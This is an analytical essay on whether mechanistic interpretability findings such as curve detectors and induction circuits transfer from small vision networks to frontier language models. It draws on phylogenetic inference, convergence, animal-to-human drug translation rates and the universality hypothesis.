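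An inference from two relatives can also be wrong if the target changed after it branched off. Until 2014, palaeontologists knew the large predator *Spinosaurus* mainly from parts of its skull and spine, and they reconstructed it with the long, strong hind legs of its relatives. A find that included hind legs showed that they were relatively weak. The inference can also fail if the relatives changed or acquired the trait independently of each other. *The appendicular myology of Stegoceras validum* therefore treats the bracket as a good null model, a starting assumption that direct evidence can overturn.

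Some traits are safer to infer from shared ancestry than others. Levy and Currie argue in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models* that the more basic a mechanism is to an animal's physiology or development, the less likely evolution is to alter it. Thomas Hunt Morgan's fruit flies were a good guide to heredity in sexually reproducing species generally, but they would have been a poor guide to diet. A mistaken inference also affects the conclusions that rest on it. The Hooper Museum's *Soft Tissues* pictures palaeontology as an inverted pyramid, in which many claims about how an animal lived rest on a few about its soft tissue. Interpretability has the same structure when someone infers a feature, builds a circuit from it and then predicts a model's behaviour from the circuit.

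### Curve detectors on a family tree of networks

If design counts as ancestry, the networks under discussion form this tree:

```
layered networks trained by gradient descent
├── convolutional classifiers (InceptionV1)
└── transformers
    ├── vision transformers
    └── language models
        ├── small language models
        └── frontier language model (target)
```

Curve detectors are a suitable trait for testing the method, because researchers have reported them both in InceptionV1 and in a transformer trained on images. Suppose the target is the image-processing component of a frontier model, and that this component is a vision transformer. Its closest relatives are then other vision transformers, and InceptionV1 is a more distant relative. Both relatives have the trait, so the inference reaches level I′. This result agrees with common sense, which is encouraging but only weak evidence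 that the method works.

Suppose the target is a language model that has only received text. On this tree, vision transformers and InceptionV1 still lie on either side of it, because all three descend from the first layered networks and the language model is more closely related to the vision transformer. The inference again reaches level I′, so following the rules leads to the absurd prediction that this text-only model contains detectors for curves in pixels.

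The error comes from the tree, which records only design, whereas the curve detectors arose from training on photographs. A tree based on training data would put InceptionV1 and vision transformers on one branch and all text-only models on another, so two vision networks would no longer bracket a language model. The right tree depends on what produces the trait, which researchers often don't know when they start.

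Biologists seldom have to choose in this way, because an animal gets nearly all its genes from its parents. Bacteria are an exception because they also pick up genes from unrelated organisms. Levy and Currie report that some microbiologists think this undermines generalisations from *E. coli* to other single-celled organisms. Networks are more like bacteria, because a developer can take the design from one predecessor, the data from a second and the training procedure from a third.

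Learned features might be inherited in a looser sense, even though each network learns its own. Currie points out in *Comparative Thinking in Biology* that no mechanism copies a mother cat's jaw into her kitten. The kitten grows a new jaw from developmental resources that it inherited. Features likewise develop afresh in every training run, from the design, the data and the training procedure. InceptionV1 and a language model share some of these resources, such as layers of weighted sums and gradient descent, but not the data or the task. A finding that depends only on the shared resources could count as inherited in this looser sense, but it is difficult to show that a finding depends only on them.

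A vision classifier alone can't form a bracket, because a bracket needs two relatives of the target. Adding a second vision network helps only if the trait comes from the networks' design rather than from training on images. InceptionV1 is better used as the distant relative, paired with a small language model that shares the frontier model's design and data type. If both networks have a trait, it is less likely to be an oddity of small language models. If only the small language model has it, the inference drops to level II or II′, though InceptionV1 may lack the trait only because image classification doesn't require it. If only InceptionV1 has it, the bracket gives no reason to expect it in the frontier model.

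Shared ancestry may not be enough to justify extrapolating from a small relative to a much larger one. Levy and Currie describe how the biologists Rosa and Seibel estimated the metabolism of the colossal squid, which weighs around half a ton and lives too deep for anyone to measure it alive. They took measurements from smaller squid of the same family and extrapolated using a general model of how metabolism changes with body size. Ancestry justified the choice of squid, but the estimate also needed the size model. A researcher going from a small language model to a frontier one needs a similar rule for how the trait changes with scale, and has to obtain it from models of several sizes.

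Outsiders can see a closed model's answers but not its activations, much as palaeontologists can see bones but not soft tissue. An answer is comparable to a bony trace only if the answer and the mechanism reliably occur together in open models and the mechanism causes the answer. Many answers fail this test. For example, correct answers about the days of the week need not come from a family of matching features.

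### Copied weights and copied designs

A fine-tuned model descends from another model. The developer copies every weight of an existing model and continues training, so the child starts out identical to its parent, a closer copy than any animal produces, and then changes. Levy and Currie consider inference from ancestry unique to biology "or near enough", but Currie's later book allows that it can extend to fields with their own analogue of descent, which fine-tuning provides. If the parent has a feature, it is reasonable to assume by default that the child has it too. That assumption becomes less safe the longer the further training lasts and the more it targets the behaviour in question.

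Developers can also copy a whole component from one model into another. LLaVA, an open model from 2023 that answers questions about pictures, uses an unchanged copy of the image encoder from CLIP. OpenAI had trained CLIP to match images with captions. Any feature of that encoder in CLIP is therefore also in LLaVA, and only its effect on LLaVA's answers is unknown. This is the strongest form of transfer from vision to language models, but it isn't evidence about how the rest of the model handles text. No frontier model is known to have inherited weights from InceptionV1.

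In *distillation*, developers train a student model on the outputs of a teacher, so the student acquires the teacher's behaviour but not its weights. The student may produce the same answers through a different internal process. Currie gives a similar example from biology: some newts grow their digits one by one, while other vertebrates form a paddle first and then remove the webbing. Claims about what the teacher does are therefore safer to carry over to the student than claims about how it does it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned existing models from Alibaba and Meta on answers written by its own larger model, R1. The resulting models inherited their weights from one company and their style of reasoning from another, and a single branching tree cannot show both lines of descent.

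Developers don't always disclose which model they started from, so researchers have tried to reconstruct family trees by comparing models' weights or the text they produce. Trees based on weights are more useful for judging whether findings about internal mechanisms transfer. Two models can produce similar text because one is a copy of the other, because one was trained on the other's answers, or because both were trained on the same web pages, and only a copy gives much reason to expect the same circuits.

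### Convergence as an alternative

Biologists distinguish *homology*, which is similarity inherited from a common ancestor, from *convergence*, which is similarity that arose independently under similar pressures. Penguin and hummingbird wings are homologous because both birds inherited them from a winged ancestor, while bat and bird wings are convergent because they evolved separately. Any similarities between InceptionV1 and a language model will mostly resemble convergence, because the two networks share so little of what shapes their features.

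Convergence can also support inferences. Currie (2013), in *Convergence as Evidence*, analyses arguments that a trait found in a particular environment in one lineage will also be found in that environment in another. The researcher needs a reason why the environment favours the trait, and evidence that the target lives in such an environment. Cats, for example, kill by clamping the throat, and a gap between their front and back teeth makes room for the windpipe. A researcher might expect an extinct animal that killed in the same way to have a similar gap.

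Marsupial predators evolved dog-like skulls at least four times, but no known marsupial evolved a cat-like one. One explanation Currie discusses is that placental molars emerge at several points in the jaw, while marsupial molars emerge at only one and then move along the jaw. Another is that newborn marsupials have to climb to the pouch, which requires a strong jaw early in life and may limit the forms that can evolve. In either case, the same way of life would not be enough to produce the same skull. *Wing Musculature Reconstruction in Extinct Flightless Auks* found that flightless auks came to resemble penguins only partly, because the two groups started from different ancestors. Losos, in *Convergence, Adaptation and Constraint*, raises the reverse problem, that species can come to look alike without having faced the same pressures.

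For networks, the pressure comes from the task and the data, and the design limits which solutions training can reach. Detecting curves helps a network classify photographs, but a text-only model faces no such pressure, so convergence gives no reason to expect curve detectors in it. Convergence does give a reason to look for superposition in a language model, because both kinds of network have more useful properties to represent than they have neurons, and most of those properties are absent from any given input. As the marsupial example suggests, however, the language model's design could still prevent superposition or give it another form.

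Vague descriptions make convergence too easy to find. Currie criticises a claim that carrion beetles and hyenas have converged because both eat carcasses. An insect and a mammal scavenge so differently that the shared label may mean little ecologically. InceptionV1 and a language model both contain "detectors" that "combine simple features into complex ones", but by that description nearly any two layered networks have converged. Similarities due to shared function also tend to disappear on closer inspection, which Currie calls the shallowness problem. This problem is most serious for claims about circuits, because they concern the details that convergence is least likely to preserve.

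### How many independent cases?

One instance of a trait in one environment could be a coincidence. Currie (2021), in *The Role of Analogy in Adaptive Explanation*, proposes two remedies, comparing close relatives and collecting many instances. Olah and colleagues did something like the second when they found curve detectors in several vision models. But those models were trained on photographs by similar methods, and often had similar designs, so they provide fewer independent instances than the number of models suggests.

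Statisticians have a formula for a simple version of this. If the results from any two of $n$ cases have correlation $\rho$, the average over all of them is as informative as an average over

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. Take $\rho = 0.5$, purely as an illustration. Twenty networks are then worth 1.9 independent ones, and no number of further networks can raise the total above two. The real correlation is unknown and will differ from one finding to another, but adding more networks of the same kind soon stops helping.

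A replication is more useful if it varies the factor in doubt. Retraining InceptionV1 from new starting weights can show that a feature didn't arise by chance. Finding the feature in a vision transformer shows that it doesn't require convolution. Neither result shows whether the feature requires images, so testing a small language model is more useful for a claim about language than testing yet another image classifier.

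In *parallel evolution*, which falls between homology and convergence, related lineages evolve the same trait separately but from the same developmental resources. *Convergence and Parallelism in Evolution* (2012) argues that attempts to draw a sharp line between parallelism and convergence fail, but that grey areas are no reason to give up the distinction. Currie imagines several lines of cats that each evolved the dental gap separately. Their similarity would be evidence about cats, whereas a marsupial with the same gap would be evidence about how the gap is related to throat-clamping.

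Networks trained with the same recipe are like closely related animals. If five frontier language models, all transformers trained on much the same web text, contain a certain circuit, a sixth made in the same way probably contains it too. The shared recipe supports that prediction but makes the five models weaker evidence about a network with a different design or different data. Similarly, the many vision classifiers with curve detectors are good evidence about the next vision classifier but poor evidence about a language model.

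### Specimens and theoretical models

Levy and Currie's paper is mainly about what kind of thing a model organism is. They contrast model organisms with theoretical models, such as the mathematician Vito Volterra's predator-prey equations from the 1920s. A marine biologist had noticed that predatory fish made up a larger share of the Adriatic's fish after the First World War interrupted fishing. Volterra built a simplified sea in which predators thrive when prey is plentiful and prey declines when predators are plentiful, and showed that fishing both would favour the prey. He knew which features his model shared with the Adriatic because he had put them there. A fruit fly, by contrast, comes from nature and serves as a *specimen*, a sample from the class that the researcher wants to describe.

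Engineers chose InceptionV1's layers, but its curve detectors emerged from training, so for learned features it is a specimen and has the same weakness as any sample of one. Levy and Currie argue that one can generalise from a specimen without relying on ancestry, by using what they call circumstantial evidence. In 1952 Hodgkin and Huxley worked out from the squid's giant nerve fibre that a nerve impulse travels as sodium and then potassium ions cross the membrane. Earlier experiments had shown that changing the concentrations of these ions had similar effects in frogs, crustaceans and other organisms. Because this broad similarity was already established across the group, the detailed mechanism found in squid probably applied to the other members too.

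This route suits neural networks better than bracketing does, because researchers can make crude measurements on many open models. If they found that deleting a certain type of direction has similar effects in InceptionV1 and in a range of language models, a detailed explanation of the effect in InceptionV1 would be a reasonable first hypothesis for the language models. The comparison would support that hypothesis only for the networks measured, and only to the extent that similar crude effects indicate similar detailed mechanisms.

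Ankeny and Leonelli object that Levy and Currie put too much weight on shared ancestry and too little on how researchers work with model organisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that ancestry is a less reliable guide when an organism and its target have had different environmental histories. This problem is especially severe when comparing a network trained on labelled photographs with one trained on text.

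Hardalupas classifies deep networks as Krogh organisms because there is no principled basis for projecting results from them. That now looks partly right. The classification fits InceptionV1 as a stand-in for language models, since no lineage connects the two at the level where features form. But it doesn't fit a model and its fine-tuned copies, where the basis for projection is better than in most of biology because the developer's records can show exactly which weights passed from one to the other.

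### The bet on bacteriophages

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt is more optimistic about how far results carry. He points to the phage group, biologists who studied bacteria-infecting viruses because these were the simplest system they could find. Most of their colleagues worked on more complex organisms, and some doubted that anything so simple could be informative. The group's discoveries included restriction enzymes, which became the foundation of genetic engineering. Jacques Monod studied the genes that the bacterium *E. coli* uses to digest lactose and discovered principles of gene regulation that also hold in humans. Steinhardt sees a similar pattern in machine learning. From about 2016, researchers found that pretraining reduces the number of examples a network needs for a new task, and the finding also held for later models that learn a task from a few examples in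 a prompt.

He anticipates the objection that all living things share ancestors and neural networks don't. He has some sympathy for it, but replies that the objection makes the phage group's success look more obvious than it was. When a result generalises widely, some mechanism is responsible, and people often recognise it only afterwards. He adds that shared ancestry guarantees little, since gene regulation differs somewhat between bacteria and humans, and some bacteria have circular genomes.

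Common ancestry is not sufficient for a result to carry over, though it may still be necessary. Restriction enzymes work on human DNA because bacteria and people inherited the same kind of DNA, and evolution tends to preserve basic mechanisms such as gene regulation. The nearest equivalents in neural networks are findings that follow from gradient descent or from the layered design. Steinhardt's example on pretraining is plausibly one of these, but most claims about particular features and circuits are not.

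One reader of his argument replied that the phage group already knew a good deal about the humans they hoped to understand. The reader thought AI researchers trying to understand future general intelligence were more like aliens with a completely different biology, who study *E. coli* to predict the intelligent beings on a planet they have never seen. Those aliens might conclude that the beings reproduce by splitting in two and find their way mainly by sensing chemicals.

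The comparison with the aliens is too pessimistic for today's language models. Researchers can look inside many of these models and discard a bad extrapolation from InceptionV1 within days, which the aliens can't do. The comparison applies better to systems that nobody has built yet. People remember the phage group because its bet succeeded, which weakens it as evidence. To estimate how often results from a simple system hold in a complex one, we would also have to count the failures.

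## How often animal results fail in humans, and how to use those rates

Drug researchers have spent decades counting how often results from a simple system fail in a complex one. They measure a *translation rate*, the share of animal results that reach a stated stage, or hold up, in humans. Published rates vary widely, partly because researchers define the term differently. No comparable rate seems to exist for interpretability, and anyone computing one will have to make the same choices about what to count.

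### From the animal study to approval

One of the broadest counts comes from Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions*. They collected 122 reviews that compared animal and human results for 367 treatments across 54 diseases. For 281 of these treatments, more than ten years had passed since the first animal study, giving them time to reach patients. Half had reached some kind of human study, 40% had reached a randomised trial, and 5% had won approval.

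| Field | Treatments | Any human study | Randomised trial | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circulatory diseases, including stroke | 166 | 34% | 29% | 1% |
| Mental health | 16 | 50% | 31% | 0% |
| Cancer | 15 | 73% | 47% | 20% |
| Muscles, bones and joints | 13 | 100% | 62% | 15% |
| All fields | 281 | 50% | 40% | 5% |

Circulatory diseases account for more than half of the treatments, and their low approval rate pulls the overall rate down to 5%. Among the other treatments, about one in ten won approval. The sample may also overstate how often animal results carry over to humans, because people are more likely to review translation in fields where some results have carried over. For 49 treatments, the first animal study came out after the first human trial, so it did not predict that trial's result in advance.

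Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (2026) chose a narrower field and a stricter definition of success in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*. They gathered 1,257 studies from 1990 to 2010 that tested treatments for acute injuries, such as burns and spinal cord damage, in rats, mice and other small animals. For 251 of the studies (20%), they found evidence that the treatment went on to human trials. From those 251 studies, they could classify the later fate of 83 drugs. Three of the 83 (3.6%) won approval as new drugs for the use tested in the animals.

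The 3.6% is a share of 83 drugs, all of which had already reached human trials. The corresponding share of all drugs tried in animals is probably lower. Multiplying 20% by 3.6% doesn't give that share, because the 20% is a share of studies, not drugs.

The definition of success affects the rate even more than the starting point does. Adding four drugs that were approved for the tested use, but with reservations (for instance, because similar drugs already existed), raises the rate to 8.4%. Adding five more that were approved only in certain countries raises it to 14.5%. Counting approval for any use raises it to 49.4%. That last group includes minocycline, an antibiotic that researchers tried on spinal cord injuries. Its approval as an antibiotic is not evidence about whether results in injured rats carry over to injured people.

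Even the strictest definition of success includes some doubtful cases. One of the three approved drugs is human growth hormone, which was tested in animals as a treatment for burns. In a later trial with critically ill adults, 44% of those who received it died, compared with 18% of those who did not.

### High agreement, few approvals

Ineichen and colleagues also report 86% concordance between positive results in animals and in people, which measures something different from the 5% approval rate. The concordance figure covers 62 treatments, each with at least five published animal studies. For these treatments, 79% of animal studies were positive, compared with 62% of clinical studies and 50% of randomised trials. The analysis compared the share of positive clinical studies with the share of positive animal studies for individual treatments, then pooled the ratios. On average, a clinical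 study was 0.86 times as likely to be positive as an animal study of the same treatment.

That is not the share of treatments on which animals and people agree. Suppose drug A succeeds in 80% of its animal studies and 40% of its human ones, a human-to-animal ratio of 0.5, while drug B succeeds in 40% of its animal studies and 80% of its human ones, a ratio of 2. Meta-analyses average such ratios on a logarithmic scale, so with equal weights the pooled ratio is exactly 1. That is the same result as if each drug had succeeded equally often in animals and people, even though the animal results favored the drug that did worse in people.

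The ratio also uses a much weaker standard than approval. It counts a clinical study as positive if the study's own authors concluded that the treatment helped, and many early studies are small and have no control group. Approval requires larger trials, acceptable side effects and a company willing to pay for the whole process. By the main count, only about one in eight treatments that reached a randomised trial won approval. For circulatory diseases, the concordance ratio was 0.88 but the approval rate was 1%.

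Ineichen and colleagues suspect that weak designs produced unreliable positive results in both the animal studies and the early trials, and that stricter trials then exposed them. Sueur (2026), in *The 5% Problem*, argues plausibly that selective reporting inflates the 86%. If only successes get published, the shares of positive animal and human studies both rise towards 100%, and their ratio moves towards 1, however well animal results predict human ones. Sueur also puts the true translation rate at or below 5%, but that is an approval rate, and the 86% would still be a ratio of positive studies after correcting for selective reporting.

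### Four scores from one table

In *Animal to human translation*, Leenaars, Kouwenaar and colleagues (2019) found that published success rates ranged from 0 to 100%. Most of their 121 sources counted drugs or other treatments, but some counted whole experiments and others single symptoms. Some defined success as a yes-or-no match between species, others as a correlation. Leenaars and colleagues suggest that translation may be unpredictable, though they also judged that the sources were at high risk of bias and that many were old.

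Even answers to a yes-or-no question can be scored in several ways. The IQ Consortium, an association of drug companies, compared animal and human side effects for 182 drugs. Its results are close to those for the following imaginary group of 1,000 drugs, 200 of which harm a certain organ in people.

| | Harmful in people | Harmless in people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful in animals | 96 | 128 | 224 |
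| Harmless in animals | 104 | 672 | 776 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of harmful drugs that the animal tests catch, here 96 of 200, or 48%. *Specificity* is the share of harmless drugs that the tests clear, 672 of 800, or 84%. The *positive predictive value* is the share of drugs harmful to animals that also harm people, 96 of 224, or 43%. The *negative predictive value* is the share of cleared drugs that are harmless to people, 672 of 776, or 87% (the Consortium reported 86%). All four scores are correct, but a writer can make the same tests look good or bad by quoting only one.

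Some studies can produce only one of the four rates. In 2000, Olson and colleagues published a survey of 150 drugs, from 12 companies, that had turned out to be toxic in people. Animals had shown a matching effect for 71% of the human toxicities. Rodents alone showed 43%, and other species alone showed 63%. The 71% is a sensitivity, though people often cite it as the general reliability of animal tests. An animal that reacted badly to every drug would have scored 100%, because the survey left out drugs that were harmless in people and so could not count false alarms.

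Sensitivity varies between collections of drugs. Liu and Fan (2026), in *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans*, note that Olson's survey found more than 80% agreement for effects on the heart and circulation. A similar study of 142 drugs approved in Japan found less than 30%.

### From a score to a probability

Someone with a positive animal result wants to know how far it should change their mind. The *likelihood ratio* answers this by dividing the probability of the result if the drug is harmful by its probability if the drug is harmless:

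$$\text{LR}_+ = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1 - \text{specificity}} = \frac{0.48}{1 - 0.84} = 3$$

A drug that harms humans is three times as likely to harm animals as a drug that doesn't. Multiplying the odds of human harm before the animal test by this ratio gives the odds after the drug has harmed animals. For example, a 20% chance of harm is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 0.75, which is a probability of $0.75 / 1.75$, or about 43%, the same as the positive predictive value in the table.

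The chance that a drug is harmful after a positive result depends on how common harmful drugs were in the group tested. If only 5% of drugs were harmful, a positive result would raise the chance to 14%, and if half were, it would raise it to 75%. Predictive values from one group of drugs therefore don't apply well to another. The likelihood ratio applies better, although it too can change if the new drugs' harms are harder or easier to detect in animals.

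A clean animal result is weaker evidence of safety than the 87% makes it seem, because calling every drug harmless without animal data would already be right 80% of the time. The result's likelihood ratio is $0.52 / 0.84$, or about 0.62, which lowers the chance of harm from 20% to 13%. In records of 7,565 drugs, Liu and Fan likewise found that for most kinds of side effect, absence in animals barely changed the odds of seeing the effect in people.

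How well a positive animal result predicted harm in humans depended heavily on how precisely the harm was described. "Hepatotoxicity", a catch-all term for liver damage, had a likelihood ratio of 2.2, while hepatitis caused by the immune system had a ratio of 322. The very high ratios need caution, because some rest on few cases and the databases don't show whether anyone looked for every effect in every drug. Still, the large contrast favours stating a transfer claim narrowly.

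Two independent positive results, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, have a combined ratio of 9, which raises a 20% chance to 69%. The second result adds much less if both tests tend to be wrong in the same cases. Going from 20% to 80% takes a combined ratio of 16, so anyone who has to be fairly sure needs either much more discriminating evidence or several tests that fail in different ways.

### Why animal results fail

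Many of the original experiments are weak. Entwistle and colleagues judged that only 18% of the studies they examined adequately described how animals were randomly assigned to groups. It was clear in only 34% that the people measuring the outcome didn't know which animals had been treated. Without these precautions, a hopeful researcher can put the healthier animals in the treated group or score borderline cases in the treatment's favor. Ineichen and colleagues describe a comparison of 37 stroke treatments in which the benefit shrank between animal studies and early human trials, and again in large trials.

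Publication bias makes weak results look strong, because studies that find nothing often stay unpublished. Williams's *Lost in Translation* reports on an analysis that found too many positive results in the animal literature and concluded that many treatments enter human trials when they probably shouldn't. The hormone progesterone did well in dozens of rodent studies of brain injury, then did no better than placebo in two trials with 882 and 1,195 patients. Progesterone, minocycline, body cooling and the hormone erythropoietin were the four treatments in Entwistle's review whose animal studies most often led to trials. None of the four has proved effective for these injuries.

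Some failures are due to differences between species. The drug natalizumab worked against multiple sclerosis in animals and in people, but the animal studies missed a severe side effect because rodents don't carry the virus that causes it. Other differences come from how researchers set up the experiment. They often test stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, while most stroke patients are old and have other illnesses. In studies of cardiac arrest, animals received the drug after about nine and a half minutes on average, and people after about nineteen. A better experiment could remove these differences in setup, but not the differences between species.

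Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga, in *Is it possible to overcome issues of external validity in preclinical animal*, think that better experiments won't fix most animal models, because the models differ too much from patients. In support, Sueur notes that more rigorous animal studies find smaller effects, and argues that if poor quality were the main problem, better studies should carry over to humans better. But the smaller effects may be closer to what happens in people, which would make rigorous studies the better guide. To find out, researchers would have to compare the results of both rigorous and careless studies with human outcomes.

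Finally, a treatment can fail for reasons unrelated to the animals. The company may run out of money or decide the market is too small. The human trial may have too few patients, use the wrong dose, or measure an outcome that misses the benefit.

### Who is to blame for failed drugs?

Researchers dispute how much each cause contributes, and an exchange in 2026 shows why this is hard to settle. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) collected figures on drug failure going back to 1963. (NAMs, or new approach methodologies, replace animals with human cells, miniature tissues or computer models.) Between 80% and 91% of the drugs that entered human trials never reached the market. About 77% of the reported reasons for failure were biological, such as toxicity or a lack of benefit. The paper says this highlights the limits of animal testing.

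Groenen objected in a letter to the journal, and Filipova, Fox and colleagues (2026) replied in *Six decades of evidence*. By their account, Groenen argued that the 77% shows where drugs fail but not why. A drug may do nothing for patients because its developers chose the wrong target in the body, the wrong disease or the wrong dose. Groenen added that human-based methods would leave the same uncertainty about targets, and that failure rates stay high partly for economic reasons. Companies drop weak drugs early, regulators ask for more, and the remaining diseases are harder to treat.

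Filipova and colleagues answered that they had only summarised reported reasons and never measured how well animal results predict human ones. They accepted that developers' decisions matter, but said that none of Groenen's sources shows that these decisions matter more than species differences. They also disputed an example from AstraZeneca, which raised its success rate from 4% to 19% after overhauling how it develops drugs. The company changed many things at once, including its use of human tissue, so the improvement can't be credited to better decisions alone.

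Groenen is right that we can't tell from the 77% how much of the failure is due to animal testing. The figure also leaves out every drug that animal tests stopped, and nobody knows how those would have done in people. Even when a test is useful, most of the drugs that pass it can still fail. Suppose 40 of 1,000 candidate drugs would work in people, and an animal test for benefit has the same sensitivity and specificity as the toxicity tests above. It would pass 19 of the 40 good drugs and 154 of the 960 bad ones. About 89% of the drugs that passed would then fail in people, even though the test had raised the success rate from 4% to 11%.

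This arithmetic doesn't rule out animal tests as a cause of drug failure either. Magee (2025), in *The 90% myth*, says that drug failure isn't due to the use of animals. That goes too far, because when a drug helps rats but not patients, the rat result failed to predict the human one, regardless of who chose the drug's target. Both sides also have a stake in the answer, since Magee's publisher, Understanding Animal Research, is a pro-research group and several of Filipova's co-authors belong to groups that oppose animal experiments.

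### Mice and human inflammation

Two teams with the same data can reach opposite conclusions. In 2013, Seok, Warren and colleagues published *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases*. They measured which genes became more or less active in the blood cells of people with severe burns or injuries, and of volunteers given a bacterial toxin, then looked at the matching genes in mice with similar conditions. Across the genes that had changed in people, the mouse changes explained at most about a tenth of the variation in the human changes.

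Two years later, Takao and Miyakawa reanalysed the same data in *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases*. They kept only the genes that had changed significantly in both species. Most of these had changed in the same direction, and the correlations were strong.

A made-up example shows how both could be right. Suppose 1,000 genes change in people and 500 change in mice. Of these, 200 change in both species, 160 of them in the same direction. These counts can produce three quite different rates of overlap.

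| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the human response do mice reproduce? | 160 of 1,000 | 16% |
| When a gene changes in both species, how often does the direction match? | 160 of 200 | 80% |
| When a gene changes in mice, how often does it change the same way in people? | 160 of 500 | 32% |

Seok and colleagues asked something close to the first question, and Takao and Miyakawa asked something close to the second. One reason to ask the second is that a gene that hardly responds in mice contributes mostly noise, which can hide real agreement among the genes that do respond. The second question is also the right one for someone who wants to use mice to study a response that people are already known to share.

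But a researcher can't use it to predict whether a new mouse result will carry over to humans, because selecting the genes that changed in both species requires the human data, which the researcher lacks. The third question is the relevant one for prediction. The same applies to neural networks. If someone pairs up features from a vision classifier and a language model, keeps the pairs that match and reports how similar they are, that similarity is little help in estimating the chance that the next feature found in the classifier has a partner in the language model.

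### What interpretability can borrow

None of these percentages applies to neural networks. Approval rates depend on regulators, markets and the diseases that companies choose to work on, and interpretability has no equivalent of approval. The differences between InceptionV1 and a frontier language model are also unlike those between a mouse and a person. The share of interpretability results that carry over could be higher or lower than 5%, and the medical figure is not evidence for either.

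The medical rates also judge animals mainly as surrogates for patients. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis of animal research and approval of therapies*, the biologist Robin Lovell-Badge says animal research tends to give a better understanding of underlying mechanisms. A mouse study can improve that understanding without leading to a drug. Likewise, work on InceptionV1 can teach researchers how to study a circuit even if none of its circuits appears in a language model, but that work would count as a failure in a translation rate.

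The list of causes is more useful, because each cause probably has a counterpart in interpretability. Labeling a feature after seeing which images excite it is like measuring an outcome while knowing which rats got the drug, so Cammarata's blind sorting of photographs was valuable evidence for curve detectors. People may not bother to write up a method that worked on images but did nothing on text. Some differences between networks are real, such as attention, while others come from the experiment, such as testing the small network on tidy drawings and the large one on messy web pages. A transfer can also fail because the team had too little computing power or trained a poor sparse autoencoder on the target, and such a failure is only weak evidence against the original finding.

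Medicine's method of measuring how often animal results fail in humans applies to interpretability better than the rates themselves do. To compute its own rate, interpretability would need a register of attempts to transfer results from small vision classifiers to frontier language models, designed to avoid the problems medicine ran into.

| What to record | The problem it avoids |
|---|---|
| The exact claim, the two networks and the result that would count as failure, all written down before the test | One group of 83 drugs gives rates from 3.6% to 49.4%, depending on the definition |
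| Every attempt, including those that people abandon | Unpublished failures make a treatment look better than it is |
| Some claims that failed in the small network, tested in the large one anyway | Drugs that fail in animals seldom reach people, so nobody knows how many would have worked |
| How the researchers chose the claim | Reviews may cluster in fields where something has already translated |
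| The controls used in both networks, and the likely reason for any failure | Failure rates mix poor predictions with weak experiments and lack of money |

Interpretability has a clear advantage over drug testing in following up negative results. Bailey, Thew and Balls, in *An Analysis of the Use of Dogs in Predicting Human Toxicology*, point out that judging an animal test requires giving the same compound to animals and people and recording both results. Doctors can't ethically give patients a drug that poisoned dogs, but researchers can take an interpretability method that failed in the small network and run it on an open language model at little risk to anyone. Without such tests, the register could show how often positive results carry over, but not whether negative results carry over just as often, so researchers couldn't calculate a likelihood ratio from it.

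A useful register would need to be fairly large. If 10 of 20 attempts succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 30% to 70%. With 50 successes in 100 attempts, it would still run from about 40% to 60%. Both intervals assume that the attempts are independent, which several tests on closely related models are not. The entries would also need sorting by type, because claims that a feature exists are likely to succeed at a very different rate from claims that deleting it changes behaviour. A single overall rate would have the same weakness as the 5% figure, which depends heavily on circulatory disease.

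Until someone builds such a register, a reader can still consider the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely a result in the small network is if the claim holds in the large one than if it doesn't. Scannell and co-authors make a similar point about drug research, where a test helps only if its scores rise and fall with the drug's usefulness in people. For curve detectors and a text-only model, the ratio is close to 1, because vision networks learn to detect curves regardless of what language models learn. For superposition it is probably higher, since both kinds of network face a similar pressure towards it, but nobody has the counts to say how much higher.

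## Whether different networks learn the same features and circuits

A finding is more likely to carry over if networks tend to learn the same things. In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed the *universality* hypothesis, which holds that analogous features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. Their anecdotal evidence was that two low-level features, curve detectors and *high-low frequency detectors*, kept turning up in image classifiers of different designs, including some trained to recognise places instead of ImageNet's objects. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side of a small region and smooth texture on the other, a pattern that often marks the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

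Olah and colleagues would also have liked evidence that the same feature forms in many models, and then that the same pattern of weights connects it to other features. Finding correlated features isn't enough, because a detector for fur and a detector for dog bodies fire on many of the same photographs.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) describes three possibilities. If universality holds in the strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and look for its entries in every new model. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few models that matter to society "and hope they stop changing every year". In between, some lessons carry over and others have to be learned again for each model. Most of the evidence since 2020 points to this middle case, so the useful task is to find out which lessons carry over, and how far.

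### Five ways for two circuits to be the same

To count how often a circuit recurs, researchers must decide what makes two circuits the same. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five senses in which they can be the same.

| Sense | Two circuits match if they |
|---|---|
| Functional | do the same job |
| Positional | sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth |
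| Developmental | form at the same point in training |
| Relational | connect to other components in the same way |
| Configurational | occupy corresponding regions in the space of weights or activations |

Trott treats the functional sense as the minimum and the others as further evidence. Induction circuits do well on most of these criteria. They continue repeated sequences, so once "Marie Curie" has appeared, the next "Marie" makes "Curie" more likely. In a transformer, one attention head records the preceding token at each position, and a later head uses that record to find what followed the current token last time. Researchers have found this pair of heads in language models of many sizes, where it appears at similar relative depths and at similar points in training.

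For an experiment, Trott chose a simpler component, the head that attends to the immediately preceding token. The Pythia language models suit this purpose because their developers trained the smaller sizes several times from different random starting weights, or *seeds*, on the same text, and saved copies along the way. Trott used nine seeds of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and gave each model English stories at 16 points in its training. If $A_h(i,j)$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from token $i$ to token $j$, the score of a head on a passage of $n$ tokens is

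$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\ i-1)$$

which is the average share of its attention that goes to the previous token.

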